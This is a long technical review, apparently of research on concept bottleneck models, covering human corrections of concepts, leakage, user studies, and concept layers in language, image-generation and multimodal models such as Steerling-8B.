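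No single rule for choosing which concepts to correct works best in every setting. Shin and colleagues found that choosing the concept expected to most reduce uncertainty about the answer did worse than random choice under sequential or joint training. In 2026, Park compared a similar uncertainty rule with Park's own rule and random choice. After five corrections on CUB, one model reached 76.1 per cent accuracy with random choice, 84.4 with Park's rule and 87.9 with the uncertainty rule. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, Park's rule did best with 78.7 per cent, against 71.4 for the uncertainty rule and 67.4 for random choice.

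In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a set of small decision trees to imitate the label predictor using yes/no concepts. For each example, the trees identify combinations of up to three concepts whose contributions differ most between the possible answers. The researchers tested the trees on bird pictures whose backgrounds changed between training and testing. Before any corrections, the trees were about four points less accurate than a linear predictor, but with seven corrected combinations they were as accurate as the linear predictor with 30. The researchers attribute part of this advantage to inserting yes/no values instead of percentiles.

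They also tried the method on text. One model predicted a rating of 5 for a restaurant review whose author had given 4 and complained mildly about loud music. The model had relied too heavily on the concept "customer expectations", which the review did not mention. The trees listed it among the three concepts to check, and one round of corrections produced the right rating. On these examples, choosing concepts with a rule based on a linear predictor's weights did worse than choosing them at random.

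### When a correction makes the answer worse

Some datasets record a concept as 0 when the photograph does not show the relevant part. Shin and colleagues selected bird images for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, then "corrected" the concepts for hidden parts to 0. The error rose to more than seven times its original level. The label predictor relies on the species' usual values, so a user who cannot see a feature should leave its value unchanged.

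An accurate correction can also cause an error. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. Because the training labels give every black tern the majority's colour, the model identifies a black tern with white underparts correctly only if it wrongly predicts that they are black. A user who corrects the colour may cause the model to misidentify the bird.

On SkinCon, correcting concepts raised the error of sequentially and jointly trained models, regardless of the rule used to select which concepts to correct. Shin and colleagues suspect that the short concept list and leakage caused this, since a correction also overwrites leaked information.

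Corrections ought to be especially useful for poor images, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested this by adding random specks to the test images. Once the researchers had corrected every concept, models with a single number per concept were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but models with concept embeddings remained much less accurate on the noisy images.

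The difference comes from what a correction inserts. A single-number unit receives the same constant for every image, so correcting every unit removes the noise entirely. An embedding unit receives c⁺, which the encoder computes from the noisy image. If the noise has distorted c⁺, the label predictor receives a vector unlike those it was trained on. Side channels have the same weakness, because a correction does not replace the information they carry. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues called this problem leakage poisoning because the extra information that helps on ordinary images makes predictions worse on unfamiliar ones.

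Their remedy, MixCEM, divides each vector into a fixed part c̄⁺, which is the same for all images, and a part r⁺(x) that depends on the image:

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺(x)

H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability, p. At p = 0.5 it equals 1, and the image-dependent part disappears. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.08, so 92 per cent of that part remains. The design relies on encoders being less certain about unfamiliar images, which the researchers observed in their tests. An encoder that is confidently wrong would still let the distorted part through.

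On noisy animal pictures with only a tenth of the usual concepts, MixCEM was up to about 48 per cent more accurate after corrections than ordinary concept embeddings. Noise can still greatly reduce its accuracy. With a quarter of the bird concepts and no corrections, both methods scored about 74 per cent on clean images, but specks on 5 per cent of the pixels reduced this to 29.7 per cent for MixCEM and 24.1 per cent for concept embeddings. Corrections cannot help if the damage to the image also hides a concept from the expert.

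### Experts who make mistakes

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that a model that responds strongly to right corrections also responds strongly to wrong ones. In the knee example, if the encoder again returns 0.2, marking a spur that isn't there adds the same 1.2 points as marking one that is.

In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train each concept predictor to output "present", "absent" or "defer", which hands the concept to a person. They designed the training around a penalty of 1 for any wrong answer, whether the model's or the person's, plus an extra λ for asking the person. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model is right about a concept 80 per cent of the time, so its expected penalty for answering alone is 0.20. Deferring to someone who is right 95 per cent of the time has an expected penalty of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the model should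 defer. If the person is right only 85 per cent of the time, the expected penalty for deferring is 0.25 and the model should answer.

They tested this on CUB with simulated people, whose concept labels were fallible, based on the original workers' stated uncertainty, but who always gave the right species when the model deferred the final answer. A model that could defer both concepts and the species did no better than one that could defer only the species, except when the penalty for deferring was so low that the model deferred nearly every final answer. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95 per cent, and the remaining mistakes limited the accuracy of the final answer.

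Deferral can still help with a particular image. In one photograph of a sparrow, grass partly covered the bird's underparts and its back was hardly visible. The model deferred five of the 112 concepts to the simulated person. Not all five answers were right, but they changed the model's prediction from the wrong species to the correct one.

### Two large studies with real users

Bogani and colleagues recruited people online for the two tasks described earlier, sorting emails as legitimate or fraudulent and telling two species of sparrow apart. After exclusions, the email study had 363 participants and the bird study had 342, or 705 in all. The researchers expected people to find the emails more familiar but the bird concepts easier to judge. They used only bird photographs that showed all six concepts, and they checked the labels by hand.

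Each person classified ten items with one of four levels of support: none, the model's prediction alone, the prediction with its six concepts, or the same display with concepts that the person could switch on and off. The model was right on eight of the ten items. Participants received no feedback on their answers, and the five most accurate people in each group earned a £5 bonus.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
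|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. When the model got an email wrong, people who saw fixed concepts classified it correctly 68 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for people who saw only the prediction. This difference only just reached significance (p = 0.047). It is evidence for displaying concepts rather than for letting people change them, since the concepts were fixed.

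On birds, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, while the group that saw only the prediction did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the prediction-only group. With all participants included, neither study shows that concepts raise overall accuracy more than a prediction alone does.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). Leaving them out made no difference for emails, but for birds it raised the group's accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for the prediction alone (p = 0.049). Most of the improvement came from birds that the model had misidentified, where accuracy rose from 60 to 65 per cent.

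This comparison needs caution because people chose whether to use the switches, and those who did may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, since the same exclusion had no such effect on emails. Their reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because extra care may help more when the answer depends on small visible details than when it depends on the tone of an email. The same doubt applies to the finding that people were right on 88 per cent of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79 per cent of the others. On emails the figures were 82 and 83 per cent.

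People mostly used the switches as intended. In the bird study, they changed 33 per cent of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5 per cent of those it had got right. For emails, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent, so most of the model's concept errors remained in both studies.

The switches also seem to have made some people more critical. In both studies, people who used the switches agreed less than the prediction-only group that the system could outperform a novice. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

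The researchers in the bird study excluded an unusually high share of participants, 209 of 551, mostly for failing attention checks. Of those who failed, 130 had been working without support. Those who remained in the group without support may have been especially attentive, so the study may understate the benefit of support.

### Earlier and smaller studies

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnose ten skin images each, with a model that was right on seven of the ten. Seven participants changed concept values, and their accuracy was 78.6 per cent, against 78.0 per cent for the other five. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's answer.

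In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Displaying the model's concepts significantly improved their play, but changing them did not. In the dermatology study, and in blackjack with a deliberately weakened model, people's changes mostly left the concept values at least as accurate as before, but the model's answers improved much less consistently. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models often gave little weight to the concepts people chose to adjust.

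Bogani and colleagues point out that the blackjack study had only 13 people per group and used sliders for properties that are either true or false, which may have confused players. The dermatology study had no group without concepts, so it cannot separate the effect of concepts from that of the prediction.

Furby and colleagues also cite a more successful case, a document recommender whose users improved the accuracy of its recommendations by 20 to 47 per cent by editing its concept values. Users presumably know what they want to read better than any model does, whereas a dermatologist and a skin model can both misjudge a lesion.

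### Conditions for a real benefit

The best evidence for corrections by real people comes from the bird study, which was set up in a way that favoured them. The participants were unsure of the answer, so they had reason to use the model. They could see each concept clearly, had only six to check, and could change each one with an on/off switch. Even then, the advantage over a bare prediction was significant only among people who chose to make corrections.

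A simulated expert meets most of these conditions automatically, because it replaces every value it is asked about with the label that the dataset counts as true. Real users left two thirds of the wrong bird concepts unchanged, and dermatologists did not necessarily adjust the concepts that mattered most to the model. A rule that selects the few concepts worth checking could narrow this gap, but researchers tested such rules with dataset labels or a few examples they had annotated themselves. It is also uncertain how well the bird result carries over to larger tasks. When a model distinguishes 200 species, users are less sure of the answer and so have more reason to consult the model, but they also have far more concepts to read.

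## Adding a concept layer to a finished language or multimodal model

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, such as 200 bird species, while a language model predicts each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A short list of concepts does not determine which token comes next, because a passage on a given subject can be worded in many ways.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) suggests roughly how much information a language model needs to produce fluent text. The method compresses a finished model's hidden state into 512 numbers, edits them and converts them back. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 3.44 to 2,807. A perplexity of 3.44 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.44 equally likely tokens. The text degraded in the same way without the edits, so the compression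 caused the damage. Compressing to 2,048 numbers instead kept perplexity at 10.9. None of these numbers had to represent a named concept, so a layer with a few dozen named units would presumably lose much more information.

Designers therefore add a side channel of unnamed units, but this can leave the named units with little effect on the output, as in image classifiers. Suppose that a "sport" unit has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5 for the token "goal". It adds 2 points to that token's logit, and the unnamed units add 3. Switching "sport" off lowers the logit from 5 to 3. But if the unnamed units also encode the topic, they can add 4.8 points while the "sport" unit adds only 0.2. The unit still detects sport correctly, but switching it off now lowers the logit only from 5 to 4.8.

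### Concept layers for classifying text

Classification avoids this problem, because the concepts only have to determine one of a few classes. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents concept layers for both classification and generation. The classification experiments use four datasets: SST2 (sentences from film reviews), Yelp Polarity (reviews of businesses), AG News (four news topics) and DBpedia (14 categories of encyclopedia entry).

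They first prompted ChatGPT for features that often appear in each class. This took one query per class and produced 208 to 476 concepts per dataset, such as "overpriced" and "amazing flavors" for Yelp.

The next step scores every text for every concept. With 560,000 texts and 476 concepts for DBpedia, asking a language model about each pair would have taken about 267 million queries. Sun and colleagues instead used a sentence embedding model, which converts the concept's name and the text into vectors, and used their dot product as the score. Scoring all of DBpedia this way took about 1.7 hours, while an 8-billion-parameter language model took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 of its texts.

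A third step corrects the scores. ChatGPT wrote each concept for a particular class, so every concept c has a home class M(c). For a text whose correct class is y, the corrected score is

S′(c) = S(c) if S(c) > 0 and M(c) = y, and 0 otherwise

Training then adjusts both the concept layer and the backbone to reproduce the corrected scores. It uses the cubed cosine similarity from the label-free image models, but compares the scores of all the concepts for one text. A ReLU function sets negative concept values to zero because their meaning would be ambiguous, and a sparse linear label predictor computes the class from the remaining values.

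The table shows percentage accuracy with RoBERTa, a small language model, as the backbone. The third row is Sun and colleagues' version of two earlier methods that use a large language model to label concepts. They trained it on only 1,000 texts per dataset because of the cost.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer, uncorrected scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
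| Concept layer, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Concepts labelled by a language model | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

With corrected scores, the concept model was within about half a point of the ordinary one. Without the correction, it beat the third model only on AG News, although Sun and colleagues describe the concept model as significantly better. With GPT-2 as the backbone, however, it beat the third model on all four datasets.

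The correction raises accuracy by about 3.6 points on average, but it does so by using the class label to change the concept labels. For example, a favourable review might praise the lobster but complain about the price. "Overpriced" belongs to the negative class, so the correction sets its score to zero, and training penalises the unit for detecting a real complaint. The unit learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". Class-level labels cause the same problem in bird models, where a "striped breast" unit partly detects species.

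Some units no longer seem to match the concepts they are named after. Sun and colleagues list the SST2 sentences that most strongly activate "clever and unexpected humor", and one is a complaint about a film that relies on knees in the crotch. The sentences for "great chemistry between actors" include several that praise a single actor.

Sun and colleagues also asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each unit's name fitted the texts that activated it most strongly. Their model averaged 4.12 and the one with language-model labels averaged 2.75, but both scored 3.47 on SST2. Workers who compared the two models' explanations for a prediction preferred those from Sun and colleagues' model half the time. The other model was at a disadvantage in both tests because it had learned from few texts.

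### Removing "overpriced"

A user can make the classifier ignore a concept by switching off its unit or deleting its weights, which Sun and colleagues call unlearning. They removed "overpriced" from the Yelp model because people in different places disagree about what counts as expensive. In their example, a customer loved the lobster tails but complained about the price, and the model had classified the review as negative. After "overpriced" was removed, "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" outweighed the other concepts, and the prediction became positive.

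The edit changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews (79 per cent) clearly said the business was overpriced. Removing "unappetizing food" changed 370 predictions, and 85 per cent of those reviews mentioned unappetizing food. The edits mostly affected the intended reviews, but about a fifth of the first group had no clear complaint about price.

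"Unlearning" overstates the edit's effect, because the backbone still encodes complaints about price and related units may still respond to them. Nor does the edit mainly correct errors. The model had classified 98 per cent of the test reviews correctly, so most of these customers presumably did give a poor rating, and the edit deliberately changes the model's correct predictions for them.

### Generating text with named and unnamed units

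For generation, Sun and colleagues started from the open-weight language model Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). They sent its hidden state through two parallel layers, one with a unit for each concept and one with unnamed units. A final linear layer converts both sets of values into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, class this as a hybrid design, which gives up part of the match between explanation and computation in return for capability.

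To stop the unnamed units from taking over the concepts' work, Sun and colleagues used adversarial training, in which two parts of a system learn opposite goals. A linear classifier tries to predict the concept from the unnamed units, and the unnamed units learn to defeat it. If the classifier gives concept k a probability of p_k, the unnamed units minimise

L_e = Σ p_k log p_k

With four concepts, this is close to 0 when the classifier gives one concept nearly all the probability, and falls to −log 4, or about −1.39, when it gives each concept a probability of 0.25. The full loss adds L_e to the classifier's error, the errors in predicting concepts and tokens, and an elastic-net penalty on the weights from concepts to tokens. The classifier is used only during training, which takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

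The concepts in these experiments were the datasets' own classes, so the AG News model had four: world, sport, business and technology. To test steering, the researchers set one unit to 100 and the others to 0, then had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt. Because the final layer is linear, setting the sport unit to 100 adds a fixed bonus to each sport-related token at every step. A separate classifier judged whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The chance level in the table is what a model would score if it ignored the setting.

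| Measure | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Concept detection, concept model | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Concept detection, ordinary classifier | 96.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Steering success | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering without adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Chance level for steering | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
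| Perplexity, concept model | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

The units needed adversarial training to control concepts reliably as well as detect them. On DBpedia, the model trained without it detected concepts just as accurately (99.3 per cent), but steering worked only 21 per cent of the time. That is three times the chance level, so the units had some effect, but detection accuracy alone would not have revealed how weak it was.

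The concept layer reduces fluency more than Sun and colleagues suggest. They measured perplexity by scoring the generated text with the original Llama 3, and they regard small differences as harmless because disfluent text can score about 500. But on Yelp, perplexity doubled, so Llama 3 assigned the concept model's tokens about half the probability, on average, that it assigned the ordinary model's. They repeated the experiment with Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). Across the three backbones and four datasets, the concept model had the higher perplexity in 10 of 12 cases. Steering success ranged from 62 to 93 per cent with Llama 2 and Mistral.

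Making a concept undetectable to a linear classifier also doesn't remove all information about it, just as removing correlations between units leaves other kinds of dependence. Suppose an unnamed unit is 0 for most topics but −1 or 1, equally often, for sport. A linear classifier couldn't detect sport from this unit, but the final layer could still use it. With a weight of 3 for "goal" and −3 for "match", the unit would make one of the two words more likely in every sports text.

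Testers can check for such remnants by training a new classifier on the finished model's unnamed units. Sun and colleagues report no such test. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports one for its own method of removing toxicity from hidden states, and new classifiers still recovered toxicity with a score of 77.1 per cent.

Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four concept units. Two detect whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two control whether the reply is benign or toxic. The chatbot detected harmful requests with 99.96 per cent accuracy on test data, and its replies followed the chosen setting 91 per cent of the time. About one reply in eleven did not, which is too many for this control to be the only safeguard. Anyone who can set the units can also ask for toxic replies.

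These experiments show that a finished language model can gain a few working controls, but they provide little evidence about explaining individual words. Fourteen topic units can explain why a text is about an athlete, but nearly everything else about the wording comes through the unnamed channel. A much longer concept list would explain more, but the adversarial classifier would have to remove thousands of concepts from the unnamed units, leaving those units with less information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses a larger list and trains the concept layer with the rest of the model from the start.

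### Known and unknown concepts in image generators

Some image classifiers already combined named concepts with a side channel for unnamed information. Image generators need that channel even more, because a list such as hair colour, eye colour and smiling leaves out most of what makes up a picture of a face. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) therefore gave their models k known concepts, trained on labels, and one unknown part for everything else.

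Each of the k known concepts is represented by a concept embedding, a vector that a user can change by replacing the concept's predicted probability. The unknown part is another vector of the same length. The generator produces the image from all k + 1 vectors.

Ismail and colleagues add a loss that keeps the unknown vector, w_u, at right angles to the known ones:

L_orth = (1/k) Σᵢ |cos(wᵢ, w_u)|

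The loss is 0 when w_u is perpendicular to every known vector and 1 when it is parallel to all of them. A loss of 0 doesn't guarantee that the vectors carry different information. Let s be 1 for a smiling face and −1 for any other. If the known vector is (s, 0) and the unknown vector is (0, s), their cosine is always 0, but the unknown vector still fully determines whether the face is smiling. The adversarial classifier in Sun and colleagues' language model would detect the shared information in this example.

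The researchers tested the design on three kinds of image generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses images into a short code and rebuilds them from it. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. For each concept, the researchers collected 1,000 generated images in which a classifier did not detect the concept, switched the concept on, and counted how many of the new images showed it.

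| Generator with concept layer | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| VAE | 10.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% |

Each of these models outperformed conventional generators of the same kind, which receive the desired concepts as an input. Going from 8 to 40 face concepts reduced performance only slightly. But success rates were low, and even the best model failed to add the requested concept about three times out of four.

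Removing parts of the GAN showed what each contributes. On the eight face concepts, success fell from 25.6 per cent to 19.9 per cent without the loss that separates known from unknown, to 16.5 per cent without the unknown part, and to 11.0 per cent without the concept labels. Removing the unknown part also ruined the pictures. Ismail and colleagues measured picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better ones. The FID rose to 44.1 without the unknown part, while the complete concept versions scored between 8.2 and 9.3, almost the same as generators without a concept layer.

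They also trained a high-resolution face generator with 8 concepts and a diffusion model with 155, mostly artistic styles and famous people, but show only sample images from these. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applies the same losses to protein sequences.

Ismail and colleagues had to train each generator with labelled images. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) avoids retraining by freezing a finished generator. In one version, an autoencoder converts the generator's hidden state into concept values and an unnamed remainder, then rebuilds the hidden state from both. The other version, a concept controller, only predicts the concepts from the hidden state. To steer the generator, it searches for a change to the hidden state that produces the desired prediction.

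The paper reports that its method steers about 25 per cent better on average than earlier work and trains 4 to 15 times faster. It also reports that Ismail and colleagues' released code did not reproduce their results, so the percentages in the table above should be read with some caution.

In the autoencoder version, every image passes through the rebuilt hidden state, so any reconstruction error affects the image even without steering. The controller version leaves unsteered images unchanged, but it isn't a bottleneck because the generator never uses the controller's concept predictions to make the image.

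### Models that take images and write text

There is little research on concept layers for models that take images and produce text. Knab and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks published by 2025, but *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (March 2026) called multimodal versions "largely unexplored".

Most work labelled multimodal classifies or retrieves inputs without generating text. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* trains a classifier that can take both images and text, with an added loss to reduce leakage. *Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) combines concepts from medical images and text for classification. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a concept layer to both the image and text sides of a CLIP-style model, then matches images with captions by comparing their concept values.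 With about five concepts per class, it averaged 71.08 per cent accuracy on four benchmarks, 2.48 points above VLG-CBM.

Other designs replace the layer of numbers with written text. *WISE* (2025) turns concepts into step-by-step explanations and trains multimodal language models on them to classify images. In *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models*, a multimodal model describes the concepts in an image, and a small classifier labels the image from those descriptions.

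*MCA-RG* (2025) comes closer to a concept layer for text generation. It generates radiology reports from image features trained to align with two lists of concepts, diseases and body parts, both taken from existing reports. A gate filters the features for each concept before they reach the language model. Each concept passes on a set of visual features rather than a single score, so a lot of information beyond the concept itself can leak through.

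The most complete set of experiments is in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, by Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026) of the Japanese company NTT. They turned three finished image-to-text models into two-step systems without any training. Such models can already write out their reasoning before they answer, but they still have access to the image, so their answers may not depend on that reasoning. The two-step systems remove the image before the second step, when the model answers.

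In the first step, the model receives the image and a question, then writes up to five short statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and an importance score from 0 to 1. For a question about the food on a plate near a fork, it wrote that a pancake is near the fork (0.95), is on the plate (0.90) and has butter on top (0.85).

In the second step, the model predicts the answer separately from each statement, using the question but not the image. The system then averages the logits, giving statement k the weight

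w_k = exp(s_k) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where s_k is its importance score. The three pancake statements get weights of about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, no statement can count more than e, or about 2.7, times as much as another.

The table compares this with a direct answer from the same model and with a simpler bottleneck that lists up to ten separate concepts. The first number in each cell is percentage accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. The second is the CIDEr score for captions, which is higher when a caption is more like those written by people.

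| Model | Direct answer | Separate concepts | Relational statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 60.7 / 21.0 | 46.7 / 14.4 | 55.0 / 20.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 44.2 / 33.1 | 12.6 / 9.1 | 17.4 / 18.9 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 61.4 / 52.9 | 45.8 / 10.3 | 48.0 / 19.0 |

The relational statements beat the separate concepts in 15 of 18 comparisons across six benchmarks, which suggests that the relations between things in a picture matter as well as the things themselves. Both bottlenecks scored much lower than direct answers. InternVL's caption score fell by almost two thirds, because five statements cannot hold the detail a good caption needs. Answering through a bottleneck was also slower, taking 7.9 seconds on one benchmark compared with 1.2 seconds for a direct answer.

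Part of the loss may come from how the system combines the statements. Each prediction uses only one statement, so the model cannot put two facts together. Giving it all the statements at once raised accuracy from 53 to 59 per cent. In the same test, using equal weights lowered accuracy to 38 per cent, a surprisingly large drop given that the weights cannot differ much. The test had only 100 questions, so neither figure is precise.

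Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced the statements to check that the answers depended on them. With better statements from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen's accuracy on GQA rose from 55.0 to 59.3 per cent. With statements that belonged to other questions, it fell to 12.4 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for a version that wrote its reasoning but kept the image. Qwen gained more from better reasoning without the image than with it, but the other models gained more with the image. Gemma gained 14 points with it and 4 without, and InternVL gained about 2 points with it and 1 without.

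Removing the image guarantees that the picture can affect the answer only through the model's statements, a guarantee missing from the designs with Sun and colleagues' unnamed units and Ismail and colleagues' unknown vector. But the model writes its statements after receiving the question, so it can put the answer in them. All three pancake statements name the pancake. A user can check them against the photograph and correct them, but they don't explain how the model recognised a pancake. There is also no fixed list of concepts, so a user cannot switch off one concept for every image, the way Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced".

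Engineers can get that kind of control over a finished multimodal model by using directions found after training. *Analyzing Finetuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025) compares a model's concepts before and after fine-tuning and computes vectors for the differences. Adding such a vector to the original model's hidden states brings out the fine-tuned concept without further training or a concept layer.

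## Training a language model with a concept layer from the start

Sun and colleagues gave finished language models at most 14 named units for generating text. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, has more than 33,000 and had them from the first step of training. It has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs concludes that a concept layer lowers a language model's performance by a small, fixed amount and that the concepts become clearer as models grow, though how much these findings mean depends on what the layer does.

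### Predicting masked words

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, whereas most language models generate text from left to right, one token at a time. During training, some of the tokens in a text are replaced with a special mask token, and the model learns to predict the originals. The share of masked tokens varies from a small fraction to nearly all of them.

The model works in blocks of 64 tokens. The hidden state at each position can draw on its own block and earlier blocks, but not later ones. To generate text, the model starts with 64 masked positions, fills in the one where it is most confident, and repeats this until the block is full. Then it starts the next block.

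Guide Labs chose this design partly because the model learns during training to treat the mask as "no information here", which helps trace an output back to the prompt. The concept layer does not depend on this design, and Guide Labs also tested the layer in ordinary left-to-right models.

### Splitting the hidden state

For each token, the backbone produces a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes h straight to a final linear layer, which computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first rebuilds it as a sum of three parts:

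h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 known concepts. Nearly all of them are topics from the Atlas pipeline, but about 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups and eight concern alignment. Each known concept has a probability kᵢ, which the model computes for every token, and a fixed vector Kᵢ, which it learns in training. k̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its probability. The second part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The residual ε is the rest of the hidden state, h − k̂ − û.

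Because the final layer is linear, the logit for a token y splits in the same way. If W_y is the list of weights for y, then

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the token is "lure" and only two known concepts are active (the numbers are invented). "Fishing" has a probability of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector and the weights for "lure" is 2.5, so it adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the logit. "Storytelling" adds 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1, which brings the total for the known concepts to 3.1. If the unknown concepts add 1.2 and the residual adds 0.4, the logit is 4.7.

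The three parts always add up to exactly h, whatever the concept vectors contain, because Guide Labs defines the residual as h minus the other two. If someone replaced every concept vector in the finished model with random numbers, the residual would change to make up the difference and the model would produce the same text. In normal use, the final layer gets exactly the hidden state it would get without the concept layer.

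Editing a concept therefore works only if the residual stays fixed. In that case, switching "fishing" off lowers the logit from 4.7 to 2.7. If the software recomputed the residual from the original h, the residual would add back exactly what the edit had removed, and the logit would return to 4.7.

So the exact sum is no evidence that the named parts mean anything. Any meaning has to come from training, which the layer does affect. Guide Labs randomly dropped some of the residual during training, at a rate of 10 per cent at first and 30 per cent later, so that the model could not rely on it completely. Late in training, it also limited each token to its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones, so each token has at most 160 concept contributions plus the residual.

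### The four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The language-modelling loss measures errors in predicting the masked tokens.

The concept loss compares the known concepts with the chunk labels from Atlas. Since the model gives each concept a probability at every token, Guide Labs combines these into the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's masked tokens:

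k_chunk = 1 − Π (1 − k_t)

For three masked tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. The loss for this concept is −log 0.64 ≈ 0.45 if the chunk has the label and −log 0.36 ≈ 1.02 if it does not.

A single token with a high probability is enough to match a chunk's label, so the model has to learn on its own which words express the concept. Small probabilities also add up over a long chunk. If 150 masked tokens each had a probability of 0.01, the chunk's probability would be 0.78, so a unit has to stay very close to zero throughout a chunk that lacks its concept. The formula treats every unlabelled concept as absent, although the annotator will have missed some that are present.

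The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent the part of h that the chunk's labelled concepts don't account for. k̂_true is the sum of the vectors of those labelled concepts, which is what the known part would be if the predictions were perfect. The loss is the squared distance between û and h − k̂_true. If û matched this target and the predicted known concepts matched the labels, the residual would be zero.

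The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from repeating what the known ones already carry. For M masked tokens, let Φ and Ψ be tables of the vectors k̂ and û, with each column's average subtracted. The loss is

‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

where d is the length of the hidden state. It is zero when no entry of û is correlated with any entry of k̂. As with the earlier example of a number and its square, zero correlation does not rule out other kinds of dependence. The reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the unknown concepts and leave the rest of the model alone.

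### Why training starts with the true labels

At the start of training, the model's concept predictions are little better than noise, so a final layer that had to use them would learn from noise. Leakage is also a risk, because the language-modelling loss rewards a unit for carrying any information that helps predict a token, even if it is unrelated to the unit's concept.

Guide Labs therefore begins by replacing k̂ with k̂_true every time. If a chunk has the label "fishing" and the model gives the concept a probability of 0.1, the final layer gets the whole "fishing" vector instead of a tenth of it. The share of replacements then falls to half by the middle of the main training run. Koh and colleagues' independent training uses true concept values throughout, but Guide Labs wanted the model to learn to use its own predictions, since it has no labels once people use it.

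Guide Labs tested how much the true labels matter in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It rated how well each concept's vector matched its name on a scale from 1 to 5. When the share of replacements fell to half, the average rating rose to about 3.7. When the share fell to zero, the rating stalled near 2.6. Benchmark scores were about the same in both cases, so they would not have revealed the problem.

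In a later stage of Steerling-8B's training, the share fell to zero and the rating barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.77. This is some evidence against leakage through the vectors, but it does not rule out leakage through the probabilities, because the rating does not measure when a concept switches on.

### How much the named concepts supply

Guide Labs summarises the split with a measure called concept contribution:

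(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

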